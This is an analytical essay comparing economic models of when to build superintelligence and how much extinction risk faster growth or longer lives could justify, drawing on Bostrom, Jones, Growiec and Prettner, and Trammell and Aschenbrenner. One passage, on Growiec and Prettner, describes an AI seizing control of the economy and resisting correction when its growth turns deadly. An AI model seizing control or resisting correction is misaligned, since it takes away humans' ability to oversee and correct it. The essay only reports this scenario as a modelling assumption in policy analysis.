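At the bar, the losses and gains from waiting another year are equal. During that year, deaths and discounting reduce the launch's expected value, (1 − P) × C, by a fraction m0 + ρ. In return, the risk falls by rP, which is worth rP × C, and people get another year of life at the old quality, q0. The formula reduces to the earlier bar for choosing between now and never when r is zero, and to Binder's bar, with mortality in place of the background hazard, when q0 is zero.

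Safety progress lowers the risk worth accepting for an immediate launch. Without discounting and at equal quality of life, the limit is 97 percent if the risk never falls, but only 19 percent if it falls by 10 percent a year. With that rate of progress, someone facing a 50 percent risk should wait 9.4 years, which raises their life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. Launching two or three years too early or too late lowers life expectancy by only a little more than 1 percent.

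Faster progress always lowers the bar, but it does not always lengthen the wait. If a 50 percent risk falls by 1 percent a year, the bar is 69 percent, so the planner should launch at once. If it falls by 50 percent a year, the bar is 3.4 percent, but the risk falls so quickly that the wait is 3.9 years. The longest wait for this starting risk, at any rate of progress, is about 9.6 years.

Longer waits require a very high starting risk and slow progress. For example, a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year justifies waiting 31 years. (The paper's table gives 14.3 years for this case, but Bostrom's formula gives 31.4, as a reader pointed out when he posted the paper on the forum LessWrong.)

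Nobody has measured r, and Bostrom uses values from zero to 99 percent a year. The basic model assumes that safety improves steadily. He relaxes this assumption in versions that include safety tests or a pause late in development.

### When impatience hastens the launch

If life after the launch is longer but no better, the formula simplifies to P* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r). A higher discount rate then always lowers P* and delays the launch, because it makes the distant extra years worth less.

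Impatience has a second effect if life also becomes better, because every year of delay postpones the improvement. Bostrom notes that discounting speeds up the launch once the difference in quality is large enough. The derivative of P* with respect to ρ shows how large it has to be. Discounting hastens the launch if

q1/q0 > 1 + (m0 − m1)/r

and delays it if the ratio is lower. The discount rate itself drops out of the condition, so raising it from 0 to 1 percent works in the same direction as raising it from 4 to 5.

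If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the threshold is 1.23, so discounting favors an earlier launch if life becomes at least 25 percent better. The table shows the highest acceptable risk and the optimal waiting time for a risk that starts at 50 percent.

| Discount rate ρ | Later life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.6%, 9.4 years | 18.9%, 9.2 years | 19.1%, 9.1 years |
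| 1.5% a year | 16.7%, 10.4 years | 22.1%, 7.7 years | 26.4%, 6.0 years |
| 3% a year | 15.1%, 11.3 years | 24.7%, 6.7 years | 32.4%, 4.1 years |
| 5% a year | 13.5%, 12.5 years | 27.5%, 5.7 years | 38.8%, 2.4 years |

Without discounting, the quality of later life hardly affects how long to wait, because 1,400 years are already worth so much more than 40, but at a discount rate of 3 percent it matters a great deal. Raising the rate from 0 to 3 percent lengthens the wait by almost two years if later life is merely longer, but shortens it by two and a half years if later life is also twice as good.

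The slower safety progress is, the more life must improve for discounting to shorten the best wait before launch. If risk falls by 1 percent a year, life must become more than 3.4 times as good. A doubling in quality is below that threshold, so with a starting risk of 80 percent, the best wait grows from 22 years at a discount rate of 1.5 percent to 31 years at 5 percent. If risk halves every year, an improvement of 4 percent is enough.

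Discounting can change the best choice from an immediate launch to something close to a permanent ban. Suppose the risk starts at 80 percent and falls by 0.1 percent a year, with no change in quality of life. A planner who does not discount launches if the risk is below 93 percent, and so launches at once. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the risk must fall to 43 percent first. The best wait is then 612 years, by which time practically everyone the planner cares about would have died.

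The highest risk worth taking cannot exceed (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r), however good later life might be. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, that limit is 19 percent without discounting and 34 percent at a 3 percent discount rate. A planner facing a higher risk should wait even if later life would be infinitely valuable, because safety progress raises the chance of success faster than mortality and discounting reduce its value.

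A generational planner can use the same formula with extinction hazards instead of death rates, because people born during the wait replace those who die. Suppose the background hazard is 0.1 percent before the launch and zero afterwards, and a 50 percent transition risk again falls by 10 percent a year. The threshold is then 1.01, so discounting hastens the launch if life becomes more than about 1 percent better.

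Without discounting, this planner waits 38 years, however much better life becomes. At a 2 percent rate, the wait is 39 years if life stays the same but 17 years if it becomes twice as good. Jones's calibration with γ = 2 falls between these two cases, since even unlimited consumption makes a year of life only a sixth more valuable, and the best wait is about 27 years. The discount rate therefore has a large effect on a generational planner's launch date only if the technology makes life much better, which depends partly on the curvature of utility.

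### Risk aversion over years of life

All these results assume that a life of 1,400 years is exactly 35 times as good as one of 40. Few people value their own lives that way. As Bostrom points out, hardly anyone would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. In a further version of the model, he therefore makes the value of x more years proportional to x^0.74, after discounting the years and adjusting them for quality. The exponent comes from studies in health economics, which typically find values between 0.65 and 0.85. It applies to years of life, whereas γ applies to consumption.

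Risk aversion makes the planner more cautious, but Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change the results. With a discount rate of 3 percent, later life twice as good, and a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, risk aversion raises the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years. The wait is 9.0 years with an exponent of 0.65, the lower end of the range.

An exponent of 0.74 implies quite mild risk aversion, however. Someone with these preferences would accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling their remaining years. With an exponent of 0.25, the same person would accept at most a 16 percent chance, which is perhaps closer to how people feel about such gambles. At this lower exponent, the best wait in the example is 11.5 years, 70 percent longer than for a risk-neutral planner. Bostrom's conclusion still holds in the sense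 that the wait is a matter of years.

Risk aversion also slightly weakens the rule that a fixed risk should be taken now or never. The model counts only future years, so a person who dies on the day of the launch gets nothing, and risk aversion makes the first few years after today especially valuable. Bostrom's table lists an immediate launch for a 50 percent risk that never falls, but under his formula it is better to wait about twenty months.

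### Old and young, rich and poor

An average remaining life expectancy of 40 years hides large differences in how long people can wait. Bostrom does not calculate results by age, but they are easy to work out from his formula. The figures below assume a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, no discounting and no change in quality of life.

| Remaining life expectancy | Risk bar | Best wait |
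|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 48% | 4 months |
| 20 years | 32% | 4.3 years |
| 40 years | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 60 years | 13% | 12.7 years |

People whose lives are poor or painful also have reason to prefer an earlier date, because they have less to lose and success would improve their lives more. Bostrom concludes that, in terms of narrow self-interest, the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable. Their actual wishes may differ, for instance because they disagree about the size of the risk or care about future generations.

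A prioritarian planner, who gives extra weight to the worst off, would therefore launch earlier than one who weighs everyone's interests equally. Bostrom argues that this holds even though poor countries have younger populations and young people can wait longer, because the age difference narrows the gap in remaining life expectancy between rich and poor countries but does not close it.

The argument also depends on who counts as badly off. Counting people with few years left as worse off gives the old extra weight and favors an earlier launch, while counting people who have lived only a short time as worse off gives the young extra weight and favors a later one. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old has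 a stronger claim to it merely for having lived less.

He finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans. In rich countries, people now around 80 probably have the shortest total lifespans, because younger people can expect decades of medical progress and those much older have already lived longer. This again favours an earlier launch, although he is unsure whether it does in poor countries, where many children die young.

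On another view, about seventy years make a full life and further years add little. The best time to launch would then be significantly later, because the young could lose the rest of a normal life while the old would have little to gain. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that very old people value their remaining time, but not how much they would value another thousand years.

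Bostrom gives no figures for how far priority to the worst off would move the date. The effect may be small where safety progress is fast, because the best wait is then short for everyone. It could be several years in the example above, where the best waits for people with 10 and 60 years left differ by more than twelve years.

### Objections to the model's assumptions

The 97 percent figure attracted much of the criticism. According to a footnote in the paper, P can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. One commenter on LessWrong observed that killing 97 percent of people so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years would then meet the condition for launching. Bostrom answered that the calculation shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. The calculation ignores how the years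 are distributed and the possibility that additional years are worth less. He added that there may be moral reasons to distinguish a lottery that kills people from letting technology advance.

The timing model gives a better reason to set the figure aside. A 97 percent risk is worth taking only if waiting cannot make the launch safer. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the highest risk worth taking is 19 percent. Even without safety progress, Bostrom's result that people should launch at once despite a 95 percent risk requires a discount rate below about 0.06 percent if quality of life stays the same.

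Other commenters called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary. One argued that a lifespan of a million years would make an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had chosen the number somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that people can gain from a risky launch. But the commenter's conclusion is wrong when safety improves at a reasonable pace. With 10 percent yearly progress, even an infinite lifespan raises the highest acceptable risk only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent. Assuming a much smaller medical gain changes the result more. If success raised life expectancy to just 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 6.4 percent, and the best wait starting from a 50 percent risk would be 19.5 years instead of 9.4.

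The gains might also be unevenly shared. If only 3,000 billionaires received the longer lives, as one commenter imagined, the world's average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. Bostrom sets aside most questions about who would benefit, so his results apply only if nearly everyone has access to the new medicine.

Medicine could also improve without superintelligence. Suppose ordinary research achieved the same low death rate, so that a launch would make life twice as good but not longer. At a 3 percent discount rate, the best wait for a 50 percent risk falling by 10 percent a year would rise from 6.7 to 14.1 years. Bostrom accepts that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, though he notes that it has been slow. Some commenters proposed making the wait less deadly through cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later.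 He replied that current methods might already work but that hardly anyone uses them.

Several commenters raised outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Bostrom's model sets the value of failure at zero. If failure were as bad as success is good, the highest acceptable risk would halve, and a planner whose risk falls by 10 percent a year would have to wait another 6.6 years.

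In this model, repeating the calculation later gives a shorter delay, because the risk has fallen while the threshold for launching stays the same as long as mortality and the discount rate do. A planner who should wait nine years now should wait eight a year from now. A commenter suspected that the calculation would give the same delay every time, so that the launch would never happen. Endless postponement requires something else, such as hyperbolic discounting or deciders who are always middle-aged.

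### Future people and the wishes of the living

The most serious objection is that Bostrom considers only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls this exclusive focus very uncharacteristic of an author whose earlier work helped to found longtermism. *Astronomical Waste*, for example, put safety far ahead of speed because of the number of people who could live later. One LessWrong critic added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled humanity's future on slim chances of immortality.

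The omission matters even to people who care mostly about themselves, because giving future people a modest weight could lead to a very different decision. Another commenter calculated what would happen if people gave up 10 percent of their life expectancy to make the launch safer for later generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait in Bostrom's model is eight months. The sacrifice extends the wait to about eleven years and cuts the risk of extinction at the launch from about 19 to 6 percent. Life expectancy falls from about 1,120 years to 1,008.

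Whether living people give future people that much weight is an empirical question. A defender of Bostrom on LessWrong pointed to falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. A critic argued that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom answered that they spend much less on such things than on present citizens, and often leave later generations in debt. The critic granted that governments do not care equally about future people, but replied that this is very different from indifference to human extinction. In the calculation with a 10 percent sacrifice, even limited concern is enough to change the result.

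Bostrom considers people's wishes for their families. An old person might want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, but a young person might want an earlier one for a parent's sake, and he expects the two effects roughly to cancel out. Haggstrom objects that this covers only relatives who are already alive. People may also want their children to have children, or humanity to continue, and no similar wish favors an earlier launch. Bostrom agreed on LessWrong that people have such preferences, but said that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside for possible future work.

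Haggstrom also doubts that the model reflects what people want for themselves. He suspects that most would reject even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life. He considers it unacceptably paternalistic to impose the gamble on them because they supposedly misunderstand their own interests. He would require informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

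When a LessWrong critic raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that one can analyse how a decision affects people's interests without settling who should make it. For example, a patient who decides whether to have an operation still benefits from knowing the odds. This answers the objection that his model assumes a planner who overrules everyone, but it doesn't provide the consent that Haggstrom asks for. Bostrom also expects the outcome to depend on processes that are neither morally optimal nor fully legitimate.

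The two also disagree about responsibility for how others use the paper. In the paper, Bostrom states that he is adopting a person-affecting perspective and that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom calls the first statement "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions while still publishing them. He fears that policymakers will take those conclusions literally.

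Bostrom wrote on LessWrong that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He sees it as one possible component of a more plausible view and thinks it is useful to work out its implications separately. He also conceded that people might well quote the paper carelessly.

Studying one ethical view at a time is reasonable, and the equations can accommodate other views, as the generational planner shows. The criticism of the presentation is harder to dismiss. In his conclusion, Bostrom says without qualification that developing superintelligence is like surgery for a fatal illness, not like Russian roulette. The comparison fits only if future people do not count, because a patient's death in surgery does not prevent everyone else from having descendants.

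## How much extinction risk faster growth can justify

Bostrom's planner accepts risk mainly to lengthen lives. Jones first asks how much risk a society should accept for faster economic growth, then adds longer lives as a second benefit. His answer depends most on γ, the curvature of utility.

### When to switch off a dangerous source of growth

In Jones's first model, a society has an AI that raises consumption at a yearly rate g and carries a yearly extinction hazard δ. The only decision is how many years, T, to run it. For simplicity, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Civilization survives with probability e^(−δT), and the survivors consume c = c₀ × e^(gT) forever after. With a constant population of N people, expected welfare is

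e^(−δT) × N × u(c)/ρ.

Running the AI for another year brings a chance δ of losing u(c), the whole utility of life. It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra dollar. The planner should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

u(c) / [c × u′(c)] = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, which is about six in the United States today. This ratio rises as people get richer, so the planner runs the AI until life is too valuable to risk for more growth.

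The stopping condition does not depend on N or the discount rate ρ. Growth and extinction both change welfare permanently from the same moment, so a lower discount rate increases the gain and the loss in the same proportion. A planner who discounts at 0.1 percent would therefore switch the AI off at the same time as one who discounts at 5 percent.

Jones assumes growth of 10 percent a year, five times the long-run American rate, and a hazard of 1 percent, which he calls "completely made up". The ratio g/δ is then 10, so the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. The table adds γ = 1.5, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's central value, to Jones's three cases.

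| Curvature γ | Rise in consumption | Years of use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 2.25-fold | 8 | 8% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

With γ = 1 (log utility), the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, where today's consumption is 1. It reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold, about three times the growth in American incomes since 1870. The planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to reach that level of consumption. With γ = 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57 percent.

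If the hazard is 2 percent a year instead of 1, g/δ is 5, which is already below the value of life today, so the planner never starts the AI, whatever the value of γ. The cutoff is a hazard of 1.7 percent a year. Under log utility, a small error in estimating the hazard can therefore determine whether the planner uses the AI for forty years or not at all.

A lower yearly hazard can raise the total risk, because the planner responds by running the AI for longer. With γ = 1, the cumulative risk is H = δT = 1 − 6δ/g, and the probability of extinction is 1 − e^(−H). For Jones's figures, H is 0.4 and the probability is 33 percent, as shown in the table. As δ falls towards zero, H rises towards 1 and the probability of extinction rises towards 63 percent. With γ = 2, the probability is at most 5.4 percent for any combination of growth and hazard, and with γ = 3 it is at most 2.9 percent.

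The acceptable risk also depends on income. At γ = 2, someone with half the average American income values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and would start the AI at any hazard below 4 percent a year. Someone with twice the average income would refuse at any hazard above 0.8 percent. Jones therefore expects poor people and poor countries to be more willing to take the risk, although a catastrophe would kill both rich and poor.

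### When the economy grows anyway

In the first model, consumption grows only while the AI is running. Suppose instead that consumption grows at an ordinary rate g₀ whenever the AI is off, and that growth and danger arrive year by year. The planner then loses less by giving up the AI, because ordinary growth eventually brings consumption to the same level. The discount rate now matters because it determines how much the planner minds the delay.

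With γ = 1, the planner stops when

ln c = (g − g₀)/δ − 6 − g₀/ρ.

With Jones's figures and ordinary growth of 2 percent, the planner uses the technology for fifteen years instead of forty at a discount rate of 4 percent, and for ten years at a rate of 2 percent. At a discount rate of 1 percent or less, the planner never starts using it. With γ = 2, the planner never starts at any discount rate below 7 percent.

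The AI becomes worth using at γ = 2 if it is much more productive. Suppose it produces growth of 30 percent a year, still with a hazard of 1 percent, and the society can pause before using it. Suppose each year of pause lowers the hazard by 10 percent, with no other danger in the meantime. The best plans are then as follows.

| Discount rate ρ | Years of use without a pause | Best pause | Years of use after the pause | Total risk with the pause |
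|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.4 | 6 years | 5.0 | 2.6% |
| 2% | 2.4 | 14 years | 6.3 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 1.1 | 23 years | 7.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 32 years | 8.4 | 0.3% |

A planner who discounts at 0.5 percent would reject the AI if it had to be used today, but would use it for more than eight years after a long pause. At discount rates of 2 to 4 percent, the pause shortens to between six and fourteen years, and the planner accepts several times as much total risk. Lowering the curvature to γ = 1 changes the pause less. It then lasts about seven years at a 4 percent discount rate and eighteen at 2 percent.

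At a discount rate of 2 percent and γ = 2, pausing is worthwhile only if safety progress lowers the hazard by more than about 4 percent a year. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the hazard has to fall by about 7 percent a year. The table leaves out the cost of safety research. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) compares that cost with the benefits of the research.

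### A single gamble on faster growth

In Jones's second model, the choice is whether to adopt AI permanently or not at all, rather than how long to use it. Adoption carries a one-off probability P of immediate extinction. If civilization survives, consumption growth changes from g₀ to g₁ and the yearly death rate from m₀ to m₁.

The planner adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date. Births enlarge the population at a rate b and deaths shrink it at a rate m, so total welfare has an effective discount rate of D = ρ − b + m. Let v be the value of a year of life today, again as a multiple of consumption. For γ above 1, total welfare is then proportional to

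W(g, m) = [v + 1/(γ−1)]/D − [1/(γ−1)]/[D + (γ−1)g].

The first term is the welfare of a society that enjoys the highest possible utility from the start. The second subtracts what people miss while growth is still bringing them towards that ceiling. Adopting the AI is worthwhile if

P < 1 − W(g₀, m₀)/W(g₁, m₁).

Jones sets v at 6, ordinary growth at 2 percent, the death rate at 1 percent and ρ − b at 1 percent, which gives an effective discount rate of 2 percent. He considers growth of 10 percent and an immediate "singularity" with unlimited consumption, each with and without a halved death rate.

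| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Unlimited consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 1 or lower, unlimited consumption has infinite utility and would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing.

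When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, which limits the extinction risk that faster growth can justify. With γ = 2, life today has a utility of 6, and unlimited consumption would raise it to 7. If the economy would otherwise never grow, an immediate jump to the ceiling would justify a risk of up to one in seven, or about 14 percent. But incomes would rise anyway, and at Jones's discount rate ordinary growth provides half of the possible gain, so the jump would justify a risk of only about 7 percent.

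For unlimited consumption with no change in mortality, the formula simplifies to

P < 1/[1 + (γ−1)v] × D/[D + (γ−1)g₀].

Here ρ appears only inside D, in the factor for ordinary growth. If g₀ is zero, that factor equals 1 and ρ cancels, as it does in the first model. ρ does not cancel completely when the AI brings a finite growth rate, because the benefits then take time to arrive and an impatient planner values them less.

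So the effect of patience depends on curvature. The table below keeps mortality unchanged and varies only the effective discount rate, which equals ρ if the population is constant.

| Effective discount rate | 10% growth, γ = 1 | 10% growth, γ = 2 | Unlimited consumption, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 24% | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| 2% | 36% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 75% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

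With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same utility, so a fast-growing society's lead in utility over a slow-growing one keeps increasing forever. A patient planner gives weight to the distant future, when that lead is very large, and will accept a high risk of extinction to get it. With γ = 2, utility has an upper limit, which the slow-growing society also approaches, but later. Without discounting, even an instant jump to unlimited consumption would bring a total gain equal to about eight years of present welfare. Extinction would forfeit all future welfare, so the acceptable risk falls to zero as the discount rate does.

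Someone who favors rapid growth for the sake of future generations therefore needs an argument about curvature as well as one about discounting.

### Why longer lives count for so much more

If AI brings 10 percent growth, halving mortality raises the acceptable extinction risk at γ = 2 from 5 to 29 percent. Jones explains that mortality reductions are "in the same units" as existential risk. Extra consumption can raise utility only up to a ceiling, whereas each extra year of life adds the full utility of being alive.

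Most of the acceptable risk in these cases comes from longer life alone. If consumption stayed the same forever, lowering the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent would reduce D from 2 to 1.5 percent and raise total welfare by a third. This gain would justify an extinction risk of up to 25 percent. Unlimited consumption adds only about two to five percentage points to the acceptable risk for γ between 2 and 3.

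Without births, the formula describes the choice of a person-affecting planner. With ρ at 1 percent, it gives exactly the figures in Jones's table. At constant consumption, the rule also matches Bostrom's condition for launching now or never, if quality of life is the same before and after. Without time preference, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years would justify a 50 percent risk to people now alive.

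For a generational planner, the result depends on what happens to births. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. If births instead fell by as much as deaths, there would be fewer, longer lives, and the population at any time would be the same as if mortality had not fallen. D would then stay the same, and the benefit of lower mortality would disappear from the formula.

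Jones's result about patience has the same cause. He lowers ρ − b to −0.45 percent, which makes D 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it. At γ = 2, unlimited consumption alone would then justify a risk of 3 percent. Adding the fall in mortality raises this to 91 percent, because the welfare of a faster-growing population is barely discounted.

He answers that perpetual population growth isn't essential. In a society where a fixed number of people are born each year, doubling lifespans would justify a 50 percent risk of extinction to a utilitarian who does not discount. But doubling lifespans also doubles the population, so a planner who does not value a larger population would have no reason to accept the gamble.

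The pseudonymous forum writer harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, points out that an AI able to double lifespans would presumably change birth rates too. If AI doubled population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the acceptable risk in Jones's model would rise from about 30 to 52 percent. Under a different welfare function, in which extra people add less and less value, the acceptable risk falls to 8 percent. Jones's generational planner therefore accepts large risks because of a view about population that many people reject. People now alive could want longer lives without holding any such view.

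### Extinction at once, later, or by degrees

Jones treats the danger as a single event at adoption. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add later dangers. They imagine AI taking over the economy's main decisions, either because competition forces people to hand them over or because the AI seizes control. Consumption grows at 1.75 percent a year without a takeover, but growth could reach 20 to 30 percent with one, since human decisions would no longer slow production.

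An AI takeover can go wrong in several ways. The AI may be indifferent to people or pursue an imperfect measure of their welfare, such as one that omits clean air. It may start with good goals but resist correction when rapid growth turns out to have deadly side effects. It may also stop working after people have come to depend on it. Growiec and Prettner model these failures as immediate extinction, extinction at a known later date, or a hazard that rises with consumption.

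The next table gives their results for 30 percent growth. The middle columns show the earliest date at which the planner would accept certain extinction in return for that growth. The last two show the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction if civilization would otherwise survive indefinitely.

| Discount rate ρ | Earliest acceptable extinction, γ = 1 | Earliest acceptable extinction, γ = 1.5 | Immediate risk, γ = 1 | Immediate risk, γ = 1.5 |
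|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 267 years | 3,567 years | 88% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 85 years | 613 years | 69% | 0.22% |
| 3% | 42 years | 196 years | 45% | 0.28% |
| 5% | 30 years | 118 years | 34% | 0.28% |

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk. Their figures support this for γ = 1, but at γ = 1.5, reducing ρ from 3 to 0.2 percent cuts the acceptable risk by more than two-thirds. As in Jones's second model, this happens because ordinary growth also approaches the ceiling eventually.

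The planner is least willing to accept a danger that grows with the economy. If the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, a planner with γ = 1.5 rejects AI unless consumption has almost no effect on the hazard. If the hazard levels off, the planner accepts a maximum of about 0.009 percent a year in the main case, where γ = 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent and growth is 30 percent.

The acceptable immediate risk of 0.28 percent in that main case is far below Jones's figures, mostly because it rests on a much higher value of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption at γ = 1.5. For an American, a year of life would be worth about $17 million, compared with Jones's $250,000.

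Using Jones's value of life and changing nothing else raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to 16 percent. His calibration has better support because it rests on actual choices about risk. Growiec and Prettner are right that curvature greatly lowers the acceptable risk. With Jones's value of life, it would be 59 percent at γ = 1. But their conclusion that AI must be almost completely safe depends on a value of life that observed behavior does not support.

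### Whether certain extinction can be worth accepting

Without discounting, Growiec and Prettner's planner would never trade survival for growth, because a civilization that lasts forever has infinite value and one that ends has only finite value, however rich it becomes. This holds only if nothing else could end civilization. A constant hazard from other dangers has the same effect as a discount rate. At γ = 1.5 and a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the planner would accept certain extinction after about 7,700 years, by which time the chance of having survived the other dangers would be about one in 2,300.

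With a positive discount rate, growth can be worth certain extinction because its benefits begin immediately, while the loss comes late and so counts for little. At 3 percent, welfare 196 years from now counts 0.28 percent as much as welfare today. The planner also accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent because, once people are close to the ceiling of utility, losing the entire future after 196 years is no worse for this planner than a 0.28 percent chance of losing it today.

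Whether this supports the policy depends on why the planner discounts. Growiec and Prettner use ρ to cover several motives, including short-sightedness, fear of one's own death and fear of human extinction. If the 3 percent were a real yearly chance of extinction from other causes, accepting the deal would be sensible, because civilization would almost certainly have ended by then anyway. But that chance would be thirty times Stern's figure of 0.1 percent.

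On a person-affecting view, extinction in 196 years counts as no loss if lifespans stay as they are, because everyone now alive will already have died. The planner could therefore accept it without discounting the future. However, if the AI also extended life expectancy to Bostrom's 1,400 years, about 87 percent of people now alive would still be living when extinction came.

A generational planner with pure time preference has a weaker case. This planner accepts that billions of people will die in 196 years, and treats each death as about 1/360 as bad as a death today. Arrow defended time preference because a zero rate would require the first generation to give up most of its income. Here the present generation would give up only the faster growth, and its income would still grow 1.75 percent a year. Appealing to special obligations does not help much either because, as Parfit argued, having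 weaker ties to people does not make it permissible to harm them gravely.

For a generational planner, then, the result is an objection to using a 3 percent rate for decisions about survival, not a good reason to accept the policy. The objection is stronger with Jones's value of life, which moves the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction from 196 years away to 63, within the lifetimes of many children alive today. A defender of the rate could accept this consequence, but would need a reason that applies to people's survival and not only to their consumption.

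The models also all assume that a society without AI faces no threat to its survival. If slow growth or stagnation is itself dangerous, refusing AI does not guarantee survival, and a higher risk from adopting it may be worth accepting.

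## When faster progress lowers an ongoing risk

A society that refuses a dangerous new technology still has the dangerous ones it developed earlier. Nuclear weapons, for example, could end civilization in any year. If later inventions would reduce that danger, slowing progress leaves people exposed to it for longer.

### Adding up risk over technology instead of time

In the December 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner build their simplest model on this idea. The hazard rate δ is always above zero and depends only on the level of technology, A, which rises without limit along a given path. Society has no separate safety policy, so technology includes both vaccines and the ability to engineer pathogens.

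Because technology passes each level exactly once, adding up the hazard over levels of technology gives the same cumulative risk H as adding it up over years:

H = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ [δ(A)/Ȧ] dA.

Ȧ is the speed of progress, the amount by which A rises per year. Dividing the yearly hazard by Ȧ gives the hazard per unit of progress. Suppose the hazard is 0.5 percent a year over a certain stretch of technology. Crossing that stretch adds 0.10 to cumulative risk if it takes twenty years, and 0.05 if it takes ten.

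Acceleration raises Ȧ at some levels of technology and leaves it unchanged at the others, so it cannot raise H. In this model, the world has to pass through the dangerous levels anyway, and acceleration lets it leave them sooner. The hazard may still climb earlier than it otherwise would have, and people who live through this may wrongly conclude that faster progress has made civilization less likely to survive.

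The result does not cover a burst of progress followed by a pause. Suppose society gets a riskier technology ten years early, then makes no further progress until the date it would otherwise have got it. If the hazard during those ten years is 0.3 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent, cumulative risk rises by 0.02.

Permanent stagnation is the worst case because the hazard stays at its present level forever, making catastrophe eventually certain. Going backwards would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again, and with enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

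### When catastrophe is certain anyway

Acceleration improves the chance of surviving forever only if the hazard eventually falls fast enough to keep H finite. If H is infinite, a temporary acceleration removes a finite amount from an infinite total, and the chance remains zero.

A permanent acceleration can sometimes give such a world a chance of surviving indefinitely. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent divided by A, and A starts at 1. If A rises by 0.02 every year, the hazard falls too slowly and H is infinite. If A instead grows by 2 percent a year, H is 0.5 and civilization has a 61 percent chance of surviving indefinitely.

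The model does not guarantee, however, that the hazard will fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that if technology has made the world more dangerous so far, anyone who speeds it up for safety's sake is relying on "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. They also cite the philosopher Thorstad, who complains that people have mostly asserted, with little defence, that the present danger is temporary. Growiec and Prettner's hazard, for example, rises with consumption, so it never goes away, at least as long as the economy grows.

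In such a world, acceleration can shorten civilization's expected life. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note this for a version of their model with safety policy, but a simple example shows it without one. If the hazard rises from 0.1 to 1 percent a year after fifty years and stays there, civilization lasts another 144 years on average. If progress is twice as fast, the hazard rises after twenty-five years and the average falls to 122. If technology stops now, the average is 1,000. The chance of surviving forever is zero in all three cases, but most people would not be indifferent between them.

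### Danger from progress itself

So far the danger has come from having a technology. To include danger from developing it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on speed as well, in the same December 2024 version. Without safety policy, their formula is

δ = k × A^α × Ȧ^ζ,

where k sets the overall size of the danger, α determines how it changes as technology becomes more advanced, and ζ determines how strongly it responds to speed. Dividing by Ȧ again gives cumulative risk:

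H = ∫ k × A^α × Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA.

The effect of speed therefore depends on whether ζ is above or below 1.

| ζ | Effect of double speed on the yearly hazard | Effect on cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (state risk only) | unchanged | × 0.5 |
| 0.5 | × 1.4 | × 0.7 |
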